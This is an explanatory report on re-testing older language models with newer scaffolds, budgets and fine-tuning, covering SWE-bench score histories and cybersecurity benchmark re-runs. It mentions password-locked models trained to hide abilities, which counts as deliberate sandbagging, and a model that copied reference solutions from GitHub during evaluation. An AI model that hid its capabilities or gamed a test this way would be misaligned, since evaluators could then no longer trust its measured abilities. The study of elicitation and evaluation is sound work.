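# Re-testing Older AI Models with Later Elicitation Methods

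## What changes when an old model is tested again

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4, a language model the company released in 2023, solved 2.7% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Lite when run inside an early program that looked up relevant text and put it in the prompt. It solved 28.3% inside a later program, CodeR.

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, which stay the same in a saved copy. The methods for getting work out of a model keep improving, as researchers find better prompts, write better software to run the model in, and let it work for longer. A re-test is a new evaluation of an old model on the same or equivalent tasks, usually to measure how much ability the first evaluation missed.

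### What goes into a score

A SWE-bench task consists of a bug report from a real open-source project and the project's code. The model has to edit the code so that the bug goes away, and tests that it cannot see decide whether it has succeeded. Before any of this can happen, an evaluator has to write a prompt, choose tools, set a limit on the work, pick the tasks and decide how to grade them. So a score has many inputs:

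score = f(weights, scaffold, prompt, inference budget, task set, scorer)

An ideal re-test keeps the same weights, tasks and scorer and changes only the scaffold, prompt and budget. Any rise in score then comes from luck or from better elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task.

A re-test needs to name the exact checkpoint, which is one fixed, saved set of a model's weights. An example is gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 whose suffix stands for June 13.

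The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts, memory and a loop in which to act. *SIA* (2026) defines it as the fixed, non-weight part of an agent, including the standing instructions, the code that carries out the model's tool calls and the code that extracts its final answer. Scaffolds vary widely. For example, the coding scaffold mini-swe-agent offers a single command-line tool and kills any command after 30 seconds, while OpenCode adds tools for reading, searching and editing files and has no such limit.

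Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable leading models. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. But in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three recent models in three scaffolds each on a repaired version of the same benchmark, and the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was less than two points for two of the models and 7.5 points for the third, Inkling. The papers may disagree partly because the two models with small gaps already solved more than 95% of the tasks and had little room to improve.

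The effect of changing the scaffold also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistent the ranking of the same models is across scaffolds. Its reliability coefficient ranged from 0.151 on the web-browsing benchmark OnlineMind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, although the lower estimate is very uncertain (interval 0.004 to 0.577). A large scaffold effect on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a large effect on another.

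Small samples also make score changes harder to interpret. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one scaffold setting raised GPT-4o's score on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench from 0.400 to 0.667. The difference was four tasks out of 15, with one trial per task.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a checkpoint's score in a given test and its score with better elicitation. Under-elicitation means testing a model with less elicitation than it needed to show its ability, whether or not anyone was at fault. Blame depends partly on whether the better methods were known when the model came out. Release-date methods are those that the public or the developer knew by then. For GPT-4, they include repeated sampling (explained in the next part of this section), which was in print by 2021. CodeR is a later method.

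### Budgets, fine-tuning and latent ability

The inference budget is the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), turns, attempts, time or money that a model may use on a task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured its effect on hacking exercises using a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with 80% probability. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when its budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. If a score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Extra budget does not help on every task. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, and AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for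 example by running code.

The accompanying technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), used simple methods to spend the extra tokens, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised its earlier turns and continued from the summary. It could also submit an answer, think again and submit another, up to 999 times. Evaluators could apply all of this to an older checkpoint without changing its weights, but they would have to report the resubmissions, because allowing repeated attempts changes what the test measures.

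Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, so strictly speaking it produces a new checkpoint. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration of its effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. A GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of them in one attempt. Codex, a model of the same size fine-tuned on public code, solved 28.8%, and further training on correct stand-alone functions raised that to 37.7%. The first step used 100 billion tokens, and it would be odd to call that mere elicitation, because the model surely learned a good deal of programming from it. The term fits much better when a few hundred examples get a model to use a tool's format correctly. There is no agreed line between eliciting an ability and teaching it, so anyone who re-tests a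 model this way has to give some reason to think that it had the ability before the fine-tuning.

A latent ability is one that a model's weights already support but that a given test did not bring out. The clearest examples come from "password-locked" models, which researchers deliberately train to do badly at some task unless the prompt contains a password. An ordinary test without the password does not reveal the ability, but the researchers know it is there because they hid it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) used such models to compare ways of bringing out a hidden ability.

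### Why one attempt is a poor ceiling

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent try. The chance that it fails k times in a row is 0.9^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^k.

| Attempts (k) | Chance that every attempt fails | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 87.8% |
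| 50 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

An evaluator who runs this task once will most likely record a failure, but one who runs it 50 times and can recognise a success will almost certainly get one. Pass@k is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which slows the rise in the average success rate as attempts are added. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt, an average of 36%. With ten attempts, the chances of success become nearly 100%, 84% and 5%, an average of 63%. Putting the 36% average straight into the formula would wrongly give almost 99%, so the formula has to be applied to each task before averaging.

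In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found the same effect when they gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite. The model solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt score by any system was 43%. If its chance of solving every task had been 15.9% per attempt, it would have solved nearly all of them within 250 attempts. The remaining 44% must mostly be tasks that the model had very little chance of solving in that setup. More attempts do not help much with those tasks, though a better scaffold might.

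To estimate pass@k without too much noise, Chen and colleagues draw n samples per task, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that pass. They then compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples in which none passes. With 20 passes in 200 samples and k = 10, the estimate is 66.0%, close to the 65.1% in the table. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the samples are independent draws from the model, so it does not fit a run in which each new try builds on the last.

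Pass@k also assumes there is a way to pick out the right answer. On HumanEval, the unit tests do this, and the version of Codex with the extra training solved 77.5% of the problems within 100 samples. When the team instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, without using the tests, it solved 44.5%. Which figure is more useful depends on the danger being assessed. Someone looking for a working software exploit can often run each candidate, but someone who wants sound advice on a laboratory procedure may have no easy way to tell the good answer from the bad ones.

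### When something else changes

Re-tests rarely achieve the ideal of changing only the elicitation. In February 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI overhauled its version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks screened by human reviewers. It upgraded the scaffold, the environments in which the code runs and the token limits together, then re-evaluated key models. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, scores rose significantly. The totals don't show how much of the rise came from the scaffold and how much from environments that had stopped breaking.

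Scoring can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro, they found 44 failed runs in which the grading program had been unable to apply its tests over the model's edits. No run failed that way with the repaired grader. An old model can therefore score higher on a re-test because the benchmark was repaired, even if the new elicitation method made no difference.

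Contamination, in which test tasks or their answers reach the model, raises scores without reflecting greater ability. The best-known source is training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, given a short hint about one SWE-bench Verified task, could reproduce the exact fix that human programmers had written. An old checkpoint has an advantage here, since its weights cannot contain anything that appeared after its training, but it can still get answers in other ways. A model with web access can look them up. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that only 237 of those successes held up after they blocked the site. Scaffolds and new fine-tuning data can also contain answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that one of τ-bench's official scaffolds loads worked examples that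 overlap with the benchmark's own test set. A re-test with later methods is more likely than the original test to use web access, a scaffold or new fine-tuning data.

### Which old models can still be tested

A re-test needs the original checkpoint, and old checkpoints survive in three ways.

Some developers publish the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the checkpoint indefinitely, fine-tune it or inspect its internals. Many evaluators instead rent access from a hosting company, and Epoch AI found that the choice of host alone changed the scores of every open model it tried. Some hosts cut responses short, and another never received the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so all three reasoning levels scored the same.

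Outsiders can use other checkpoints only as dated snapshots served through the developer's API, and only until the developer shuts them down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that gpt-4-0314 went offline on March 26, 2026, and gives October 23 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613. By November OpenAI had set December 11, 2026 for the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 and January 14, 2027 for the remaining snapshots of GPT-4o. It may sell some developers dedicated access after a shutdown. From January 6, 2027, no customer can start a new fine-tuning job on OpenAI's self-serve platform, so most outsiders will have only prompts, scaffolds and budgets for elicitation on the snapshots it still serves.

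Developers hold the remaining old checkpoints privately. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic commits to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, and lists lost research on past models as one of the downsides of retiring them. Claude Opus 3, which left general service on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Keeping the weights makes a re-test possible, but only for Anthropic and those it gives access. Repeating the original test faithfully would also require the old scaffold, environments and grader, which the commitment does not cover.

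A product name is not enough to identify the model tested, because the same name can refer to different weights. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT's paying users currently have. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a change to it on August 6, 2026, and OpenAI changed it again on October 7. Someone who tested "chat-latest" in July and again in November could not attribute a higher score to better elicitation. "GPT-4" has the same problem in a milder form, because OpenAI sold several snapshots under that name. In its 2024 article, OpenAI specifies which snapshot of GPT-4o it tested but attributes the 2.7% and the 28.3% only to "GPT-4", so some of that gap may come from different weights.

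### Why missed ability matters

Developers increasingly justify releasing a model by citing tests in which it failed to do something dangerous. Such a failure shows only that the model did not do the task under those conditions. For this reason, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* treats prompt-based tests as giving a lower bound on ability, meaning that a model can do at least what it did in the test.

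OpenAI had this use in mind when it published the GPT-4 figures. It used SWE-bench as one of the tests to judge whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomous action under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking catastrophic risks. It saw the variation in scores between scaffolds as a reason to consider what outsiders might later add to a model, and to repeat evaluations as often as needed, not only before release.

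Re-testing an older model is most useful while the developer can still act on the result. If a re-test shows that a model on an API is more dangerous than previously thought, the company can restrict it or switch it off. But it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded or stolen. Anyone with a copy can use the scaffolds and fine-tuning methods that researchers publish later, and as the price per token falls, they can also afford larger token budgets than they could have when the developer ran its tests.

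## Leaderboard histories: one model under successive scaffolds

Public leaderboards score many teams on the same tasks, so when several teams submit the same checkpoint with different scaffolds, their scores form a rough history of how well people have learned to use it. SWE-bench's leaderboards contain several such histories. In one, GPT-4's score rose from 2.7% to 28.3%.

### How the benchmark works

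Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the ones that fixed a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and required at least one test to go from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. A model's edit has to make the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that passed before.

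The average issue report has 195 words, and the average project has 438,000 lines of code. The human fix changes about 33 of them. Much of the work is therefore finding the right lines in a codebase far too large to fit in a prompt.

Most teams now report scores on subsets of SWE-bench. For SWE-bench Lite, Jimenez and colleagues chose 300 self-contained bug fixes to make the benchmark cheaper to run. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject correct answers. The screening removed 68.3% of them, and OpenAI picked 500 from the rest. The subsets differ in difficulty, so a higher score on one than on another does not show that a model has improved.

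### GPT-4 Turbo from 2.7% to 28.3%

OpenAI's article doesn't specify the checkpoint, but the papers behind these two scores do. Both scores came from gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, so none of the rise is due to different weights.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports Lite scores for this checkpoint in four setups. *CodeR* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) added a fifth in June 2024.

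| Setup | What the model could do | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Read files that a keyword search had picked, then write one patch | 2.67% |
| Plain shell | Run Linux commands and see the results | 7.33% |
| Plain shell with a worked example | The same, after seeing a demonstration | 11.00% |
| SWE-agent | Use search, viewing and editing commands designed for models | 18.00% |
| CodeR | Follow a fixed plan in five roles, with help from tests in locating the bug | 28.33% |

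The retrieval setup chose which files to show the model by ranking them on the words they shared with the issue report. With room for 27,000 tokens, it found none of the files that the human fix had changed in almost half of the tasks. The model then had to write a patch, a list of lines to add and remove in a strict format, without running anything. Only 29.67% of GPT-4 Turbo's patches on Lite were well-formed enough to apply to the code. Many of the failures are therefore weak evidence of whether the model could fix bugs.

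Better search would not have been enough by itself. Jimenez and colleagues also tried showing GPT-4 just the code that the human fix had changed, with 15 lines on either side. It solved 3.4% of the full benchmark. (This run apparently used an older checkpoint, gpt-4-32k-0613.)

A shell let the model browse the project's files, edit them directly, run code and see the output. SWE-agent kept the shell and added simpler commands. Its search returns a short summary of at most 50 matches, and its file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. Its edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. If an edit introduces a syntax error, the scaffold discards the edit, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again.

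Yang and colleagues removed these features one at a time. The score fell from 18.0% to 10.3% without the edit command, to 15.0% without the syntax check, and to 12.7% when the display showed whole files instead of 100 lines. A search tool that showed its matches one by one was worse than no special search command. With that tool, the model tended to step through all the matches and use up its budget, and it solved 12.0% of the tasks, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search command.

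CodeR reused many of SWE-agent's commands but divided the work among five roles, all played by the same checkpoint:

1. A manager chooses one of several plans written in advance by people.
2. A reproducer writes a test that triggers the bug.
3. A fault localizer runs tests and records which code each one executes. Code that failing tests run and passing tests mostly skip is the most suspicious.
4. An editor changes the code.
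5. A verifier runs tests on the result. If the problem remains, the manager can make a new plan or give up.

Chen, Lin and colleagues tested the parts of CodeR on 50 of the tasks. The full system solved 11, the version without fault localization solved 7, and the version without the roles and plans solved 5. Both parts seem to have helped, though the numbers are small.

CodeR also had a higher spending limit than SWE-agent, at $8 per task instead of $4. This may not matter much, because SWE-agent submitted 93% of its successful fixes before its budget ran out. When Chen, Lin and colleagues re-graded the same patches in their own environment, the scores fell slightly, from 18.00% to 16.67% for SWE-agent and from 28.33% to 27.33% for CodeR. Neither the budget nor the grading comes close to explaining a tenfold rise.

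OpenAI did not build any of these scaffolds. SWE-agent came from Princeton, and CodeR came from Huawei and several research institutions about seven months after the checkpoint's release. This supports OpenAI's August 2024 conclusion that a risk assessment has to allow for what outsiders may add later. But OpenAI compared the worst scaffold on the leaderboard with the best, which makes the elicitation gap as large as possible. An evaluator who had given the model a plain shell and a worked example would have started from 11.00%, and CodeR would have raised that score about 2.6-fold.

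### A change of tasks that looks like a better scaffold

OpenAI's article contains another large jump, which comes from a new task set rather than a new scaffold. GPT-4o (gpt-4o-2024-05-13) scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, using the Agentless scaffold both times.

OpenAI saw the jump in scores as evidence that the original benchmark had underestimated models. To check whether the jump came only from Verified having a larger share of easy tasks, it compared scores within each difficulty level. Scores rose within levels too, which is consistent with OpenAI having removed nearly impossible tasks.

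A real scaffold comparison for GPT-4o shows a smaller difference. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that the model scored 23% on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent and 33.2% with Agentless.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% and 62%

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified in one simple scaffold to forecast how fast AI agents would improve. The scaffold had two shells and a file editor, and it stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in it. The best public scaffold known to use the same model, from the makers of the coding assistant Aide, had reached 62.2%.

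Anthropic released two checkpoints under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the simple scaffold, the June 2024 checkpoint (claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620) scored 26.9% and the October 2024 checkpoint (claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022) scored 33.1%. The AI Agent Index's *Aide* page lists the model behind Aide's record only as "Sonnet 3.5". It was probably the October checkpoint, because when Anthropic introduced that checkpoint, it wrote that no model had yet passed 50%.

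The gap is 29 points if Aide used the October checkpoint and 35 if it used the weaker June one, so this uncertainty has a limited effect on the comparison. The comparison would be misleading in the other direction only if Aide had help from another model.

Other scores for the October checkpoint fill in the range. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard lists it at 38.0%, and Anthropic's own scaffold reached 49%.

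| Checkpoint | Who ran it | Score on Verified |
|---|---|---|
| claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 | Pimpale and colleagues | 26.9% |
| claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 | Pimpale and colleagues | 33.1% |
| claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 | HAL | 38.0% |
| claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 | Anthropic | 49% |
| "Sonnet 3.5", no date given | Aide | 62.2% |

Pimpale and colleagues' result and Anthropic's differ by 16 points, even though the two scaffolds look very similar. Both used a short prompt, a shell and an editing tool. But Anthropic let the model work until it stopped on its own or filled its context of 200,000 tokens, and many of the successful runs took hundreds of turns. Pimpale and colleagues' limit of 50 messages would have cut those runs short. That limit may explain much of the gap, though confirming this would take a run that changed only the limit. Anthropic also put a lot of effort into describing its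 tools clearly and making them hard to misuse. For example, it required full file paths after the model made mistakes with relative ones.

Outside developers soon got better results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Anthropic had. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Ganhotra, 2024) reports that the open-source scaffold OpenHands ranked third on the leaderboard in late December 2024, while Anthropic's own entry ranked ninth, although both used the October checkpoint. A developer's score at release can therefore be lower than the model can achieve, even when the developer has tried to get a good one.

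### Epoch AI's re-run in 2026

One organisation ran the same benchmark before and after the February 2026 overhaul described earlier, which removes some of the differences between teams. But Epoch AI's changelog gives no before-and-after scores for any named model, and its default chart omits results from before the overhaul.

An earlier comparison suggests how low the old scores could be. In June 2025, Brand and Denain reported for Epoch AI that DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the tools Epoch AI used at the time. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for the same model with Agentless. Brand and Denain also noticed that some models often failed to call their tools, which made the whole task fail.

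Small repairs to a scaffold can fix this kind of failure. Dettmers (2026) describes small open models that solved no tasks because they kept calling functions by slightly wrong names. When Dettmers matched each wrong name to the closest real one, the models solved 7%. Some of the remaining runs failed because the model left out the tag that closes a tool call. Adding the missing tags raised the score to 14%. The models could now use the tools, though they were no better at programming.

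Epoch AI's new scaffold may have raised scores in this way, but the environments and token limits changed with it. Another possible cause is that Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its systems, but this could change a score by at most 3.2 points. Leaving them out would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard by only 0.1 points.

The effects of the other changes are harder to separate. Epoch AI now allows 2 million new tokens per task, plus 20 million cached from earlier turns. Models almost never reach these limits, but that doesn't show how often they reached the old ones. To measure how much each change contributed to the gain, Epoch AI would have to run the same checkpoints with one change at a time, as in experiments that vary only the scaffold.

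### Problems with using leaderboards as evidence

People mostly notice the best entry on a leaderboard. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) covers all 147 entries on SWE-Bench Lite and Verified up to May 2025. On Verified, 24 entries used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their median score was 51.2% and the highest was 63.4%.

Some of this gap would appear even if every scaffold were equally good. On 500 tasks with a true success rate of 50%, chance gives scores a standard deviation of at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 points. The highest of 24 equally good entries would on average score a little over four points above the typical one. The actual gap is 12 points, so most of it must come from something other than chance.

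The scaffold need not explain the difference in scores, because the entries also mix models. The one at 63.4% used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write code and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model to choose the best of several attempts. The coding tool Aider scored 26.3% on Lite, a record in May 2024 according to Aider (2024). Martinez and Franch's data show that it combined GPT-4o with Claude 3 Opus, so its score is not a step between SWE-agent and CodeR in the history of gpt-4-1106-preview. Martinez and Franch could not identify the models used in 18 of the 79 entries on Verified.

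GPT-4's own history is incomplete because of the same lack of detail. Martinez and Franch list ten entries on Lite that used GPT-4, the best of which scored 48.67%. If that entry used only gpt-4-1106-preview, CodeR's score was still far below what the checkpoint could do. But their table does not include the snapshot, so it is unclear whether the entry used that checkpoint alone.

Teams also adapt their scaffolds to the benchmark. Chen, Lin and colleagues chose one of CodeR's settings by testing it on tasks from Lite. This probably had little effect, since a wide range of values worked equally well. Yang and colleagues were more careful and used separate development tasks, but they designed SWE-agent around GPT-4 Turbo. With retrieval, Claude 3 Opus (claude-3-opus-20240229) had scored 4.33% on Lite, compared with 2.67% for GPT-4 Turbo. In SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus scored 13.0% and GPT-4 Turbo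 scored 18.0%. So a scaffold that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is.

Pimpale and colleagues point out that the best scaffolds often include separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again, all designed with SWE-bench in mind. The gain from such prompts is real on these tasks, since the model does fix the bugs, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would improve as much at, say, attacking a computer network.

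Finally, two entries under the same leaderboard rules can have very different inference budgets. According to Aider, Lite accepts only results from one attempt per task, without the hints that come with the dataset. But a scaffold can generate many fixes internally and submit the one it rates highest, which counts as one attempt.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures.

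Of the 138 tasks in the audit described earlier, 35.5% had tests that required one particular way of writing the fix. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. This matters most where the tests are unfair, because a model that has memorized the published fix can supply details that the tests require but the description omits. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the project's later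 release notes.

Scores have since gone much higher. On September 1, 2026, the top scores listed by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, were 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, 96.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. OpenAI's audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks have serious faults, yet Claude Opus 5 failed only 15. Either many of the faulty tasks were easier than the auditors thought, or the newest models have learned or can guess what the hidden tests require.

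Vals AI's results also suggest that elaborate scaffolds matter less for recent models on this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in the simple mini-swe-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-swe-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. But with Claude Opus 4.8, mini-swe-agent cost $1.92 per task, against $0.67 for Claude Code, so its lead may come from a larger effective budget.

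Older checkpoints may have been trained on some of the answers too, since all the tasks come from public projects and half of the Verified tasks date from 2020 or earlier. Memorisation alone cannot explain gpt-4-1106-preview's rise from 2.7% to 28.3%, because any memorised fixes were in the weights from the start. But a better scaffold could have helped the model recall them, for instance by leading it to the right file.

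The evidence on whether GPT-4 models relied on memorised fixes is mixed. Jimenez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a quarter of the benchmark, giving it the files that the human fix had changed. It solved 1.96% of the tasks from before 2023 and none of the later ones, but with so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues found no correlation between the age of an issue and SWE-agent's success, which makes it less likely that memorised fixes account for most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain in that scaffold.

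## Outside teams that repeated published cybersecurity tests

Similar evidence exists for hacking, where failing to detect an ability can have worse consequences. In 2024, two outside teams repeated published cybersecurity tests on which language models had done badly and got much higher scores. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, reported raising scores from 5% to 100% on one part of a Meta benchmark and from 24% to 76% on another. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, reached 95% on a set of hacking puzzles where earlier scores ranged from 29% to 72%.

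These headline figures combine results from different models, attempt counts and scoring rules. Both teams also published better-controlled comparisons, in which the gains are sometimes smaller but still large.

The tests are easy by current standards. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten runs, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in three. The 2024 results are still useful because the teams tested the same models with several levels of elicitation.

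### Project Naptime

In *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta tested whether models could exploit flaws in programs of about 100 lines. They generated many of the programs at random so that models could not have memorised the answers. The model saw the source code and had to reply with a single input that would trigger the flaw. It could not run the program, and the answer format did not allow for reasoning.

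Project Zero repeated two parts of the benchmark, both about errors in how a program handles memory. In the buffer overflow tests, an input that is too long overwrites a neighbouring value. The model gets 0.5 for changing the value at all and 1.0 for changing it to the required one. In the memory corruption tests, it gets 1 for triggering the flaw and 0 otherwise. Meta queried each model several times and averaged the scores, and GPT-4 Turbo got 0.05 on the buffer overflow tests and 0.16 on the memory corruption tests. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

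Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero thought this setup was unrealistically hard, because human researchers find flaws by trying something, watching what happens and trying again. Their scaffold, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger for inspecting programs as they run. The scaffold automatically checked the result when the model reported that it had finished. The model had several attempts at each task, each up to 16 steps long, and the best one counted.

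Glazunov and Brand also re-ran Meta's original prompt, which gives a baseline from the same team. These are their scores for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, easy solution removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

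The rise from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows compares an average over single attempts with the best of ten. When both scores are based on single attempts, the score still rose from 0.02 to 0.71. Repeating Meta's prompt more times would not have closed the gap. Every success Glazunov and Brand got that way earned half marks, so they expected the score to level off around 0.50. In Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo fully solved every test within ten attempts.

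The headline result for memory corruption is much less reliable. Glazunov and Brand list Meta's score for GPT-4 Turbo as 0.16, so the 24% must be another model's score from Meta's study. They also added AddressSanitizer, a tool that catches memory errors an ordinary run can miss. With Meta's prompt unchanged, this doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32. All the memory corruption scores in the table include this tool, and with it included, Naptime added only four points with one attempt. It added 34 points with 20 attempts, because extra attempts helped much more when the model could test its ideas.

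Some of those successes were too easy because many of the generated programs contained an unintended shortcut to a crash. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, Naptime's lead with GPT-4 Turbo at 20 attempts shrank to 23 points, which is probably the best estimate of how much the scaffold helped that model find the intended flaws. With a single attempt on the corrected tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in Naptime (0.22) than with Meta's prompt (0.27).

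Neither team specifies which snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo it used for these tests, so they may have used different ones. Any difference probably matters little, because when Glazunov and Brand used Meta's prompt and crash detection method, they got scores of 0.02 and 0.16, close to Meta's 0.05 and 0.16.

The benefit varied a lot between models. On buffer overflows with 20 attempts, Naptime raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.02 to 0.99 but GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from 0.19 to 0.21. Smaller models had trouble chaining several tool calls together. They also did worse because the prompt did not mention that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. Adding one sentence to fix this raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 in Naptime. Glazunov and Brand expected the sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo as well, so its poor score may be due more to the prompt than to the model.

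Even the best Naptime scores could be improved. Letting Gemini 1.5 Pro take 32 steps instead of 16 raised its score on the original memory corruption tests from 0.60 to 0.76.

Glazunov and Brand partly shared Meta's view of the practical risk. They wrote that these tools needed substantial progress before they could help with security researchers' daily work, since real research requires working out where to look in a large system. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (Willison, 2024) describes how Project Zero soon used a system based on Gemini 1.5 Pro to find an unreported flaw in the database engine SQLite. A model of that name had scored at most 0.02 on the buffer overflow tests with Meta's prompt.

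### Palisade and InterCode-CTF

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, players break into deliberately vulnerable systems or decode files to find a hidden string, the flag. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 such puzzles from picoCTF, a practice site at high-school level. The model uses a Linux command line to attempt them.

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, compare Palisade's 95% with three earlier results:

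- The benchmark's creators tested GPT-4 in 2023, and it solved 40 of 100 tasks.
- Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0, and it solved 24 of 81, which Palisade gives as 29%.
- EnIGMA, a scaffold from September 2024 that lets models use interactive tools, solved 72 of 100.

Palisade's own agent solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%) in up to five attempts each. It planned with o1-preview, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, and chose commands with GPT-4o. So the rise from 29% or 40% to 95% reflects newer models as well as better elicitation. Because nobody in this comparison re-tested Gemini 1.0, the 95% does not show how much ability DeepMind's test missed.

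The task sets differ too. Palisade left out 15 tasks: 12 that needed unavailable internet resources, two that needed vision and one whose answer was out of date. If EnIGMA failed all 15, it solved 72 of the other 85, or 85%. The gap between it and Palisade's agent on the same tasks could therefore be as small as ten points.

Fortunately, Turtayev and colleagues also ran a single checkpoint, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, with different agents on the same 85 tasks.

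| Agent | Planning model | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
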